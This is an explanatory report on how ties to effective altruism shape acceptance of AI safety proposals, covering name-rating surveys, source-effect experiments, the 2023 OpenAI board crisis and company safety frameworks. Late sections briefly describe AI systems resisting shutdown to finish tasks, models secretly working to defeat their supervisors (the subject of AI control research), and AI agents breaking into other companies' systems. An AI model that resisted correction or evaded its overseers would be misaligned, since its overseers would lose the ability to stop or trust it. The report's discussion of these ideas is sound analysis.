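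## Whether a movement's name changes what people accept

Experiments can measure how strongly people react to a proposal's source, as a senator would by abandoning a testing bill after hearing that effective altruists wrote it. Researchers have tested how the public feels about the movements' names and how much a political party's endorsement changes people's opinion of a policy. But nobody seems to have shown officials or managers the same AI safety proposal with and without a tie to effective altruism.

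### How people rate the names

The most direct evidence comes from three pilot studies by Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research group. Longtermism came last in both of the studies that included it. Neither Rethink Priorities nor Open Philanthropy, which partly funded the studies, had an obvious motive to make longtermism look bad.

In one survey experiment, about 2,100 American adults rated how much they liked or disliked ideas such as effective altruism, existential risk reduction and longtermism on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned people to see only the names, only a short description of each idea, or both, which helps separate dislike of a word from dislike of what it means. Most names did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer to an unexplained phrase. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups. Even people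 who never saw the word rated the idea lower than the others after reading that a key moral priority is to improve a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". A new name would probably not make longtermism popular, which supports the critics who say they object to the ideas.

Names made some difference. Among people who saw the names without descriptions, "global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular and "existential security" was not, although both refer to protecting civilisation from disasters.

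In another of the studies, about 1,200 British adults rated each name shown with its description. AI safety averaged 6.00 on the seven-point scale, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving and action on climate change. The middle of the scale is 4, so the average respondent mildly liked even longtermism.

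Rethink Priorities also estimated how often a person would rate one idea above another. AI safety would be rated above longtermism about 78% of the time, above effective giving 61% of the time, and above global catastrophic risk reduction 51% of the time, which is practically a tie. From the ratings, the researchers calculated that about 70% of people would choose effective giving, the second-lowest-rated idea, over longtermism if they had to pick one. Participants were not asked to make this choice.

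The remaining study described each cause in different ways to about 1,400 American adults. For AI, some read about using research and regulation to make advanced systems safe, while others read about preventing threats that could cause human extinction. The more controversial wording was generally less popular. For pandemics, the wording made no difference, even though the more controversial version mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. Rethink Priorities suggests that such a warning may no longer have sounded alarmist after Covid.

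The Hugging Face break-in may have had a similar effect for AI. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which tested messages on American conservatives, found that a real example of harm was needed to make catastrophic risks seem plausible. The break-in reminded respondents of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but after hearing about present problems and future risks they grudgingly accepted government regulation. This response to evidence would help a safety proposal regardless of who wrote it.

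People are also bad at guessing which names the public will like. Rethink Priorities put six of its questions to forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market, who got four wrong. They gave a 72% chance that the British would prefer effective giving to AI safety, and a 67% chance that the British would prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction. Confident claims that a label is harmful or harmless deserve some suspicion when they come without data.

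Someone can like the name "AI safety" and still oppose a law that would delay a product they want, and participants in the studies read nothing about drawbacks or opponents. They also rated the movements themselves, whereas the source effect concerns a proposal that someone in a movement supports. A person who finds longtermism unappealing may not care that a longtermist drafted a rule on reporting accidents. Each participant rated several ideas and probably compared them, which could make the differences larger than they would be for people who came across only one. Rethink Priorities advises against changing one's mind very much until larger studies repeat the results.

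### How many people know the names

A label can only put off people who recognise it. Between February and April 2025, in the second wave of its Pulse survey, Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 American adults which terms they had heard of. About 12% chose "effective altruism". But 8% chose "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. If people who had never heard of effective altruism claimed to know it at that same rate, the true share *a* would satisfy

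0.12 = a + 0.08 × (1 − a)

which makes *a* about 4%. The researchers went further and asked people to explain the term. Only 1–2% gave an answer that even alluded to the movement's main ideas, and around 1% clearly knew what it was. "Longtermism" did worse than the invented term, with 5% claiming to have heard of it.

Polls that don't check what respondents know about a movement can be very misleading. In 2023 YouGov reported that 22% of 1,000 Americans said they were familiar with effective altruism. Moss (2023), in *Are 1-in-5 Americans familiar with EA?*, replied that 19% of the 6,130 people in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey had said the same. After checking what people knew, Moss put the true figure at between 1% and 3%. YouGov also found that people viewed the movement very favourably, but most of them were probably reacting to the positive associations of the words "effective"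 and "altruism".

Among Americans who actually knew of effective altruism in 2025, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. The 2024 results were less clear. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reported that 51% of those who met the stricter standard of knowledge were positive and 38% negative, compared with 70% and 22% under the looser standard. One reader concluded that people like the movement less as they learn more about it. The researchers replied that the stricter group included anyone who mentioned a connection with FTX, so it was bound to contain more people who knew about the scandal. All nine respondents who alluded to FTX were negative. The stricter group included only 39 of the survey's 4,890 respondents, so the 51% could easily be off by 15 points.

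In 2025, people who knew of both effective altruism and FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who knew only of effective altruism. This doesn't prove that FTX caused the difference, since people who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways, but it fits the earlier surveys of the public.

Far more people have heard of Bankman-Fried than of the movement he supported. About 20% of American adults claimed to know his name and 16% claimed to know FTX, compared with 4% for Open Philanthropy. The shares who claimed to know MacAskill and Bostrom were about the same as the share who claimed to know a person the researchers had made up. An opponent trying to turn voters against a safety bill would therefore reach many more of them by mentioning Bankman-Fried than by mentioning effective altruism.

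The survey also gave people who had never heard of effective altruism a description of it that mentioned its work on poverty, factory farming and AI. In 2025, 57% of them responded positively, down from 64% the year before, and 7% responded negatively. The positive share fell from 73% to 67% among Democrats and from 59% to 50% among Republicans, so Republicans had begun to view the idea less favourably well before the Trump administration attacked the movement in 2026.

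No newer survey of awareness seems to be public, though those attacks must have introduced many people to the name. Singer (2026) wrote in October, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. The essay cites *The Economist* but gives no percentage or sample size. Pulse had already found majority support in 2024 and 2025, so Singer's claim does not show whether the attacks changed anyone's mind.

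People's views of AI risk are much easier to measure, because people can hold them without having heard of any movement. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, asked 2,818 of the Pulse respondents to rate statements about AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. Concern about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, and the view that companies should speed up AI development averaged −0.3. None of the statements mentioned a movement. This suggests that acceptance of the basic concern is fairly high when it isn't tied to a movement, but the survey didn't measure how far acceptance would fall if it were.

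In 2024 Republicans and Democrats gave AI risk similar ratings for importance, according to Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*. Their ratings were further apart on climate change, which has become politicised. Democrats gave it an average of 8.7 and Republicans 5.8.

### What a political label does to a policy

Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) reports the classic experiments on whether people judge a policy by its supporters. Cohen, a psychologist then at Yale, gave liberal and conservative students a report about a proposed welfare programme. The generous version of the programme paid a family with one child about $800 a month, and the harsh version paid $250. Some students also read that one party supported the programme and the other opposed it.

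Once students knew the parties' positions, the content of the programme hardly affected their support for it. Liberals supported the harsh version if Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one if Republicans did. Across three studies, the party's position outweighed both the policy's details and the students' own ideology, even when they were thinking carefully. In a fourth, Cohen found that the party's position affected what people assumed about the policy's factual qualities and moral meaning.

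Something similar could happen to a safety bill. An official who hears that effective altruists wrote a bill requiring companies to report accidents might assume that it also creates a licensing system or leads to a halt in development. The official might then oppose the bill because of requirements it doesn't contain, while sincerely believing that they were objecting to its content.

Cohen's participants denied that their party had influenced them, although they thought it influenced other people. This makes it hard to learn about the source effect by asking people about it. The reasons Dietterich and van Erven gave for criticising the AI Impacts survey may well have been the real ones, but someone reacting to the survey's funding might have given the same reasons. Similarly, safety advocates who blame a bill's defeat on their opponents' prejudice could be underestimating how much their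 own loyalties affect their view of the bill.

An opponent's name can reduce support for a proposal more than an ally's name increases it. Psychologists call the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it "reactive devaluation." During the Cold War, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans on the street about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of people thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

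People had some reason to be suspicious of Gorbachev, who was unlikely to offer a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union. An official might similarly suspect that an advocacy group has left something out of its summary of a bill. Reading the bill should remove most of that suspicion, but reading a proposal does not always remove the effect of its source. In a later experiment by Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Ross, Jewish Israelis read a real Israeli peace proposal and rated it lower when they believed it came from the Palestinians.

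More recent work suggests that labels and arguments affect people separately. In 2023 Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand published an experiment with 4,531 American Democrats and Republicans, covering 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Some participants were told that their party's leader, Joe Biden or Donald Trump, disagreed with the message. The leader's position often moved them more than the message did, but the message still persuaded them about as much as it persuaded participants who weren't told the leader's position.

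Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good argument raises support for a testing bill by 6 points and a president's opposition lowers it by 10. If partisans ignored the argument once they knew the president's view, support would fall by the full 10 points. The 2023 results suggest that the argument would still have its effect, so support would fall by about 4 points. An argument can therefore work on people even if they end up less supportive than they were at the start.

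Information about the policy itself may also help. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes experiments by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which clear policy information made people rely less on their party's position. Encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. A safety group worried about its reputation should therefore tell readers exactly what a proposal requires, not just ask them to keep an open mind.

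These results don't apply directly to effective altruism. Americans have usually identified with a party for years, and Cohen's students had few other clues about an unfamiliar policy. Hardly anyone outside the movement feels as strongly for or against effective altruism, so its name should affect most people less. That could change if a party's leaders treat the movement as an enemy. A Republican who has never heard of longtermism can still learn that the president's officials condemn the people behind a bill, and then respond to the effective altruist label as they would to a party label.

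### Small in public, large in a committee

For a whole audience, the effect of a tie is:

change in support = share who know of the tie × average change among those who know

Suppose 60% of people would support a safety bill from an unknown author, and that learning of its tie to effective altruism makes someone 20 percentage points less likely to support it. The table shows the effect on support in three audiences. All the figures are illustrative, although the 2% awareness figure is close to the share of Americans who knew of the movement in 2025, and Rethink Priorities thinks awareness at elite American universities could be over 10%.

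| Audience | Share who know of the tie | Support without the tie | Support with the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 2% | 60% | 59.6% |
| Students at an elite university | 10% | 60% | 58% |
| Legislative committee | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Among the public, the change of 0.4 points is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. In a committee of 20 members, a change of 20 points turns a 12–8 vote for a bill into a 12–8 vote against it. Someone who looked only at public opinion would wrongly conclude that the label was harmless.

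Researchers should therefore look for the effect among officials, executives and their staff, who are much more likely than the average American to know about the movement. In the Pulse surveys, awareness was highest among people with high incomes and advanced education, and among those between about 25 and 45. Many legislative aides and AI company managers fit that description, though no survey seems to have asked them directly.

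The average can also hide opposite reactions. If the tie makes half of a committee's members 10 points more likely to support a bill and the other half 50 points less likely, the average change is −20. An AI company whose safety staff came through the movement's courses might respond much more warmly than a ministry, so a survey that combined the two could find an average effect near zero even if the effect in each was large.

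Public opinion still matters indirectly. If voters came to dislike the movement, legislators would have a reason to avoid its proposals even if they didn't object to them personally. In the discussion of the 2024 survey, Moss argued that elite and public views are not fully independent and that action is difficult when the public is opposed. At present, far more voters worry about AI than know about effective altruism. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 71% of American voters expected AI to affect society badly.

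### The missing experiment

A direct test would give officials or managers a one-page safety proposal, such as a duty to report serious accidents, and ask whether they would recommend adopting it. Everyone would read the same requirements, but a random half would also read that a group funded by effective altruists had helped write the proposal.

The comparison group should read about a funder of similar size with no connection to the movement. If its members read nothing about funding, any difference between the groups might only show that people distrust proposals with a wealthy backer. Both descriptions should be true, because misleading officials about a real policy would be unethical and could damage trust in later research. The researchers could choose a proposal that several organisations had helped to write and tell each group about a different organisation.

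The experiment should also vary the reason for the proposal. Half of the readers in each group could see a case based on cyberattacks and fraud, and the other half a case based on human extinction. The results might look like this invented example:

| Reason given for the proposal | Support with another funder | Support with an effective altruist funder |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and fraud | 60% | 50% |
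| Human extinction | 45% | 35% |

Here the tie lowers support by 10 points whichever reason is given, and the argument about extinction lowers it by 15 points whoever the funder is. People who think the tie holds AI safety back and people who think critics object to the ideas themselves would both be partly right. If the percentages within each row were equal, changing the name would not affect support.

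Varying the cost would test whether managers use the label as a pretext for rejecting expensive proposals. Some managers could read that the proposal would cost their company $100,000 a year, and others that it would cost $50 million. If they rejected the expensive version equally often whichever funder was named, cost would explain their resistance better than the label.

Afterwards the researchers should ask participants what the proposal required, to see whether the tie made them imagine provisions that weren't there, as Cohen's work suggests it might. They should also ask participants to explain effective altruism in their own words, since Pulse showed that people's saying they have heard of it is poor evidence that they know what it is.

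Finding enough participants would be the main difficulty. For a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* requires roughly

n = 3.9 / d²

people in each group. A difference of 20 points (*d* = 0.2) needs about 100 people per group, while a difference of 10 points needs about 400. The United States has around 7,400 state legislators. If a tenth of them replied, researchers could compare two groups of 370 and would probably detect an effect of 10 points, but they would often miss one of 5. Testing the reason or the cost as well would stretch the sample further. AI company managers are fewer and harder to reach, so each would have to judge several proposals, with the tie attached to some of them at random.

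A survey would miss proposals that staff discard before officials see them. To measure this screening, researchers could offer legislative offices a real briefing on AI accidents, mention the effective altruist funder in half of the invitations and another funder in the rest, and compare how many offices in each group accept.

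## What happened in companies with and without ties to the movements

Nobody has run that experiment on managers, so the best evidence about them is what their companies have done. OpenAI is the most informative case because its board members with ties to effective altruism lost their seats within a week in November 2023, and the company then had to decide what to do about safety without them.

### The split inside OpenAI

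*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes a "Safety clan" at OpenAI that included many early effective altruists. Its members took the possibility of an AI catastrophe more seriously than the company's executives did. Several of OpenAI's commercial successes, including its tools for writing code, began as safety projects. Hao reports that many in the clan came to feel that Sam Altman had turned their work against its purpose.

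One early split at OpenAI was over its contract with Microsoft. OpenAI's charter promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. While OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's first investment in 2019, Dario Amodei made keeping this clause his top demand, and Sam Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, according to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic.

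According to the same investigation, Holden Karnofsky, who held the board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant, objected when OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit. He thought the plan undervalued the nonprofit that controlled the company. Notes from the time show that he voted against the plan, but the minutes record an abstention, which OpenAI says several employees remember. The plan went ahead, so the seat let him argue with OpenAI's leaders but not stop them.

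### The removal of Sam Altman

By late 2023 the board had six members: three who worked for OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three outside directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora). Other directors had recently left. Their departure mattered to Sutskever, who said in sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board.

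Two of the four OpenAI directors who removed Altman had clear ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded the Georgetown University think tank where she was director of strategy, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main charities. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) said D'Angelo also had "deep ties", because he had worked with Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. These business connections are weak evidence that he shared the movement's philosophy. Sutskever feared advanced AI, but he had come to that view as one of the field's leading researchers. OpenAI had told a journalist in September that none of its directors were effective altruists. Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes, so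 Toner and McCauley could not have done it without both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if he did not return, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Nearly all the employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They had money at stake, since a planned sale of staff shares would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever also signed the letter, and later testified that he was trying to save the company.

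Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo, who had voted with them, stayed on with two new directors, former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and economist Lawrence Summers.

### What the directors and witnesses have said

Toner's account of Altman's firing has changed little since 2023. In December of that year she said the decision was about trust rather than AI safety, and that the board did not want to slow OpenAI's work (Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The following May she said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's caution (Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In testimony that a jury heard in May 2026,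 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she again described a pattern of dishonesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Witnesses with no known ties to the movement supported her. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). He opened his 52-page memo to the outside directors by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

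Altman told the court that he is honest and trustworthy. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But the jury was deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk by abandoning its charitable mission, not why the board acted in 2023.

The memo has its own weaknesses. Sutskever admitted that he had believed Murati's accounts without checking them with the others involved. One of those accounts was about whether Altman had tried to avoid a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and Sutskever still didn't know whether the review had taken place. He also said the board's process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience. The testimony is good evidence that the directors distrusted Altman, but weaker evidence that each accusation was correct.

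Trust and safety were connected, because directors need accurate information about safety reviews whatever they think of longtermism. An employee once asked McCauley about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of OpenAI's new model without a required safety review. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. McCauley testified that the board doubted what Altman told it at a time when the stakes were rising (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

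OpenAI's own inquiry did not blame effective altruism either. In March 2024 the company summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never released a full report, and Mowshowitz considers the investigation mostly fake. Still, if the investigators had found an effective altruist plot, OpenAI would have had good reason to announce it.

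The best evidence for such a plot comes from the weekend after the vote. Sutskever testified that the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy about the idea, but no other director opposed it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. In questioning him, OpenAI's lawyer linked Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky and his wife, Daniela Amodei. Those connections may well have made the call with Anthropic easier to arrange. But the talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles. They show what the directors considered after removing Altman, which may not be why they removed him. OpenAI's charter had also provided for helping a rival, but only one close to building AGI.

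*The Wall Street Journal* reported that two days before the vote, OpenAI executives were worrying on an internal channel about the press portraying the company as "a bunch of effective altruists". One wrote that OpenAI needed more independence, meaning distance from the movement. This looks like a source effect among the kind of people no survey has reached. It also worked against the directors who were supposed to supervise those executives, and some of the executives may have seen the movement's bad reputation as a convenient reason to remove a critic.

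### How the industry explained it

Because the board stayed silent, others explained the firing. McCauley testified that the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". *The New Yorker* reports that Altman's adviser Chris Lehane blamed rogue effective altruists. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI for the whole world. The week before, when people were questioning OpenAI's unusual structure but his investment was not yet in danger, Khosla had asked, "who freaking cares?"

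The story that effective altruism led OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman spread easily because the collapse of FTX had already ruined the movement's reputation, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted. Within three days of the firing, Roberts (2023) compared the two scandals in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. The Daily Beast blamed fear of AI in *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. Neither writer could have read Sutskever's memo or the testimony about it, which became public much later.

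Tallinn drew a different lesson, telling Semafor that the crisis had shown "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He still worried about AI, but doubted this method of controlling it. Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in *The Economist* in 2024, arguing that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. If they are right, AI companies need outside regulation regardless of who sits on their boards.

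Semafor's reporter instead blamed the movement's culture, writing that its followers seemed more effective on message boards than in boardrooms. Sutskever's remark about inexperience partly supports her. But directors without ties to the movement would have faced the same employees and investors, with the same money at stake, if they had dismissed a popular chief executive and refused to explain why. The ties made the directors easier to discredit, but it is hard to say whether a board without such ties would have won.

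### OpenAI's safety teams after the crisis

In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling systems smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, which it never got. Four people who worked on or with the team told *The New Yorker* that it received between 1% and 2%, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained, Murati told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it saved the better hardware for profitable work.

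Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI then dissolved his team. Later that year it closed a group that studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked in that group, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that its mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. In April 2025 twelve former employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to file a brief in Musk's case. One of them told Fortune (2025) that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

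Toner and McCauley, who had ties to the movement, were both on the board when OpenAI promised the computing power and for the team's first four months, but they could not make the company provide it. Their later departure therefore does not fully explain what happened.

OpenAI's written rules became stricter. It published its first frontier safety framework in December 2023, about a month after the two directors left. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model to allow more safety tests. In February 2026 the company hired its new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Later that year it admitted outside assessors. OpenAI gave long-term safety research less staff and computing power than it had promised but became more committed to rules that can delay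 a release, so whether it "abandoned safety" after the crisis depends on the kind of adoption considered.

### Eight companies compared

The table covers the leading American developers and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips they use and also trains its own models. The strength of a company's ties is a judgement based on its founders, early funding and staff. The last column lists public cases in which a company delayed or restricted a model for safety reasons.

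| Company | Ties to the movements | First framework | Outside testing | Release delayed or limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | September 2023 | METR staff inside the company | Claude Opus 4 (2025), Claude Mythos (2026) |
| OpenAI | Strong until 2023, moderate since | December 2023 | Four embedded assessors | Open-weight model (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Moderate | May 2024 | Includes the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | No public case |
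| Microsoft | Weak | February 2025 | Little published | No public case |
| Amazon | Weak | February 2025 | Outside specialists helped test Nova Premier | No public case |
| Meta | Weak | February 2025 | Little published | No public case |
| xAI | Weak | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | METR measured Grok 4's abilities | No public case |
| Nvidia | Weak | 2025 | Little published | No public case |

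Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards that its policy required. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos from general release and worked with cybersecurity companies to fix the thousands of software flaws the model had found. But despite its strong ties to the movements, Anthropic also loosened its rules. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training whenever safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on.

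"No public case" is weak evidence that a company has never held a product back, because companies seldom announce it when they do. The other columns can also make a company look more careful than it is. Google DeepMind had a framework when it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but it published no safety report on the model for about three weeks. xAI missed its own deadline for a final framework and released Grok 4 in July 2025, more than a month before publishing a safety report.

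The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* provides outside grades for five of the eight companies. In the December 2025 edition, its reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The institute isn't neutral between the movements and their critics, since Tallinn helped to found it and has invested in Anthropic. But its reviewers gave no company, including Anthropic, better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

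### Separating the ties from everything else

The three companies with the strongest ties were also the first three to publish frameworks. If the order had been random, the chance of this would have been

1 / C(8, 3) = 1/56

where C(8, 3) is the number of ways to choose three companies from eight. That is less than 2%, so the pattern is probably not luck. But the same three companies also had the most advanced models in 2023 and early 2024, and a developer at the frontier has the most use for rules about dangerous capabilities. Either the ties or the technical lead could explain the order.

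Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI published their frameworks or drafts later, in February 2025, because the promises they had made at the 2024 summit fell due then. This suggests that the movements did more to invent the practice than to spread it.

The movements may also have influenced companies they did not help to start. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, co-founded DeepMind, where Tallinn was an early investor. No company in the table shows what a developer would do if it had never encountered the movements' ideas.

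xAI is useful for separating a founder's beliefs from a company's practice. Musk told the court that AI could end up "killing us all" if people developed it for profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Yet Campbell, whom his own lawyers had called as a witness, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him about safety. Anthropic and the early OpenAI had many employees who had joined because of the danger and were prepared to resign over it. The movements' recruitment may therefore have mattered more than what any chief executive believed, although one company is a thin basis for that conclusion.

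In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Microsoft and Meta both have weak ties to effective altruism, so those ties can't explain why they disagreed. Their businesses might, since Microsoft sells software to large organisations that want to see evidence of compliance, while Meta was giving away open-weight models that it could not recall.

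Ties to the movements, founders' fear of AI, business models and legal duties could therefore each help explain what the companies did. Even if each factor were a yes or no, the four could combine in 16 ways, and there are only eight companies to compare. Future comparisons are also getting harder because California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, so having one is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

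### The same ideas in other vocabularies

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

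Researchers close to the movements studied this problem a decade earlier. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked how to build a system that does not resist correction. A machine that is trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Microsoft's ranking addresses this directly, since a model that follows it would put stopping ahead of finishing its task.

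Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related argument in October. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and to ensure that an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. His proposal resembles "AI control", a research programme that Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research set out in 2023. They looked for ways to get useful work from a model even if it is secretly trying to defeat its supervisors.

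Nadella's argument could also have come from standard practice in banking and computer security. Banks stop one employee from both requesting and approving a large payment, and security engineers give each program only the access it needs. Someone could extend those habits to AI without having read anything by an effective altruist, especially after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and made the comparison with a dangerous insider easy to draw.

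On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A frontier safety framework works in much the same way as the proposed limits, except that each company sets its own thresholds.

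The suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has *N* words, and just before each one the model gives the correct word a probability *p*. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always assigns the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) A limit might therefore bar a lab from training a model with a perplexity below an agreed number until the lab had shown that its safeguards worked.

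Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but criticised this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so the limit would push companies towards that kind of training. The two companies disagreed about measurement, but neither disputed that some abilities should wait for safeguards.

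One way to tell whether two proposals share an idea is to check whether the same behaviour would violate both. A model that ignored an order to stop would violate Microsoft's code, fail Nadella's test for an insider and behave in a way that *Corrigibility* warns against. By that standard, all three share the same central requirement.

Companies can still have different reasons for the requirement, and some of the differences matter. Suleyman has argued that companies should not build AI that appears to be conscious, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves open whether Claude has interests that matter morally. Companies that agree on an off switch today might disagree if a model asked them not to use it. The word "humanist" is therefore partly a statement about whose interests count, and it would reassure critics such as Hendrycks in a way that "longtermist" would not.

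As of early December 2026, executives have endorsed all three proposals only verbally. Microsoft has not yet used the draft code in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Altman and Brockman's limits depend on an agreement that other laboratories have not made. New vocabulary has made the ideas easy for these executives to endorse, but nobody knows yet whether they will delay an important product to follow them.

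### Leaders who reject the "doomers"

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023 and compared AI doomers to an apocalyptic religion. He gave technical reasons, arguing that language models lack an animal's understanding of the physical world and that intelligence does not imply a desire to dominate. He also feared that safety rules would leave a few companies in control of AI. He proposed instead to build systems that would pursue their objectives within built-in guardrails, which is also a proposal for keeping AI under human control, although he would not have called it AI safety.

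Meta's practice matched LeCun's views fairly closely. Its first framework, published while he worked there, covered the human misuse of AI for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta committed to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk in those areas. The framework set no threshold for loss of control, a danger LeCun thought imaginary. This supports critics who say that they object to particular ideas, because someone who was merely avoiding the movement's reputation would have had little reason to adopt some safety measures and leave out others.

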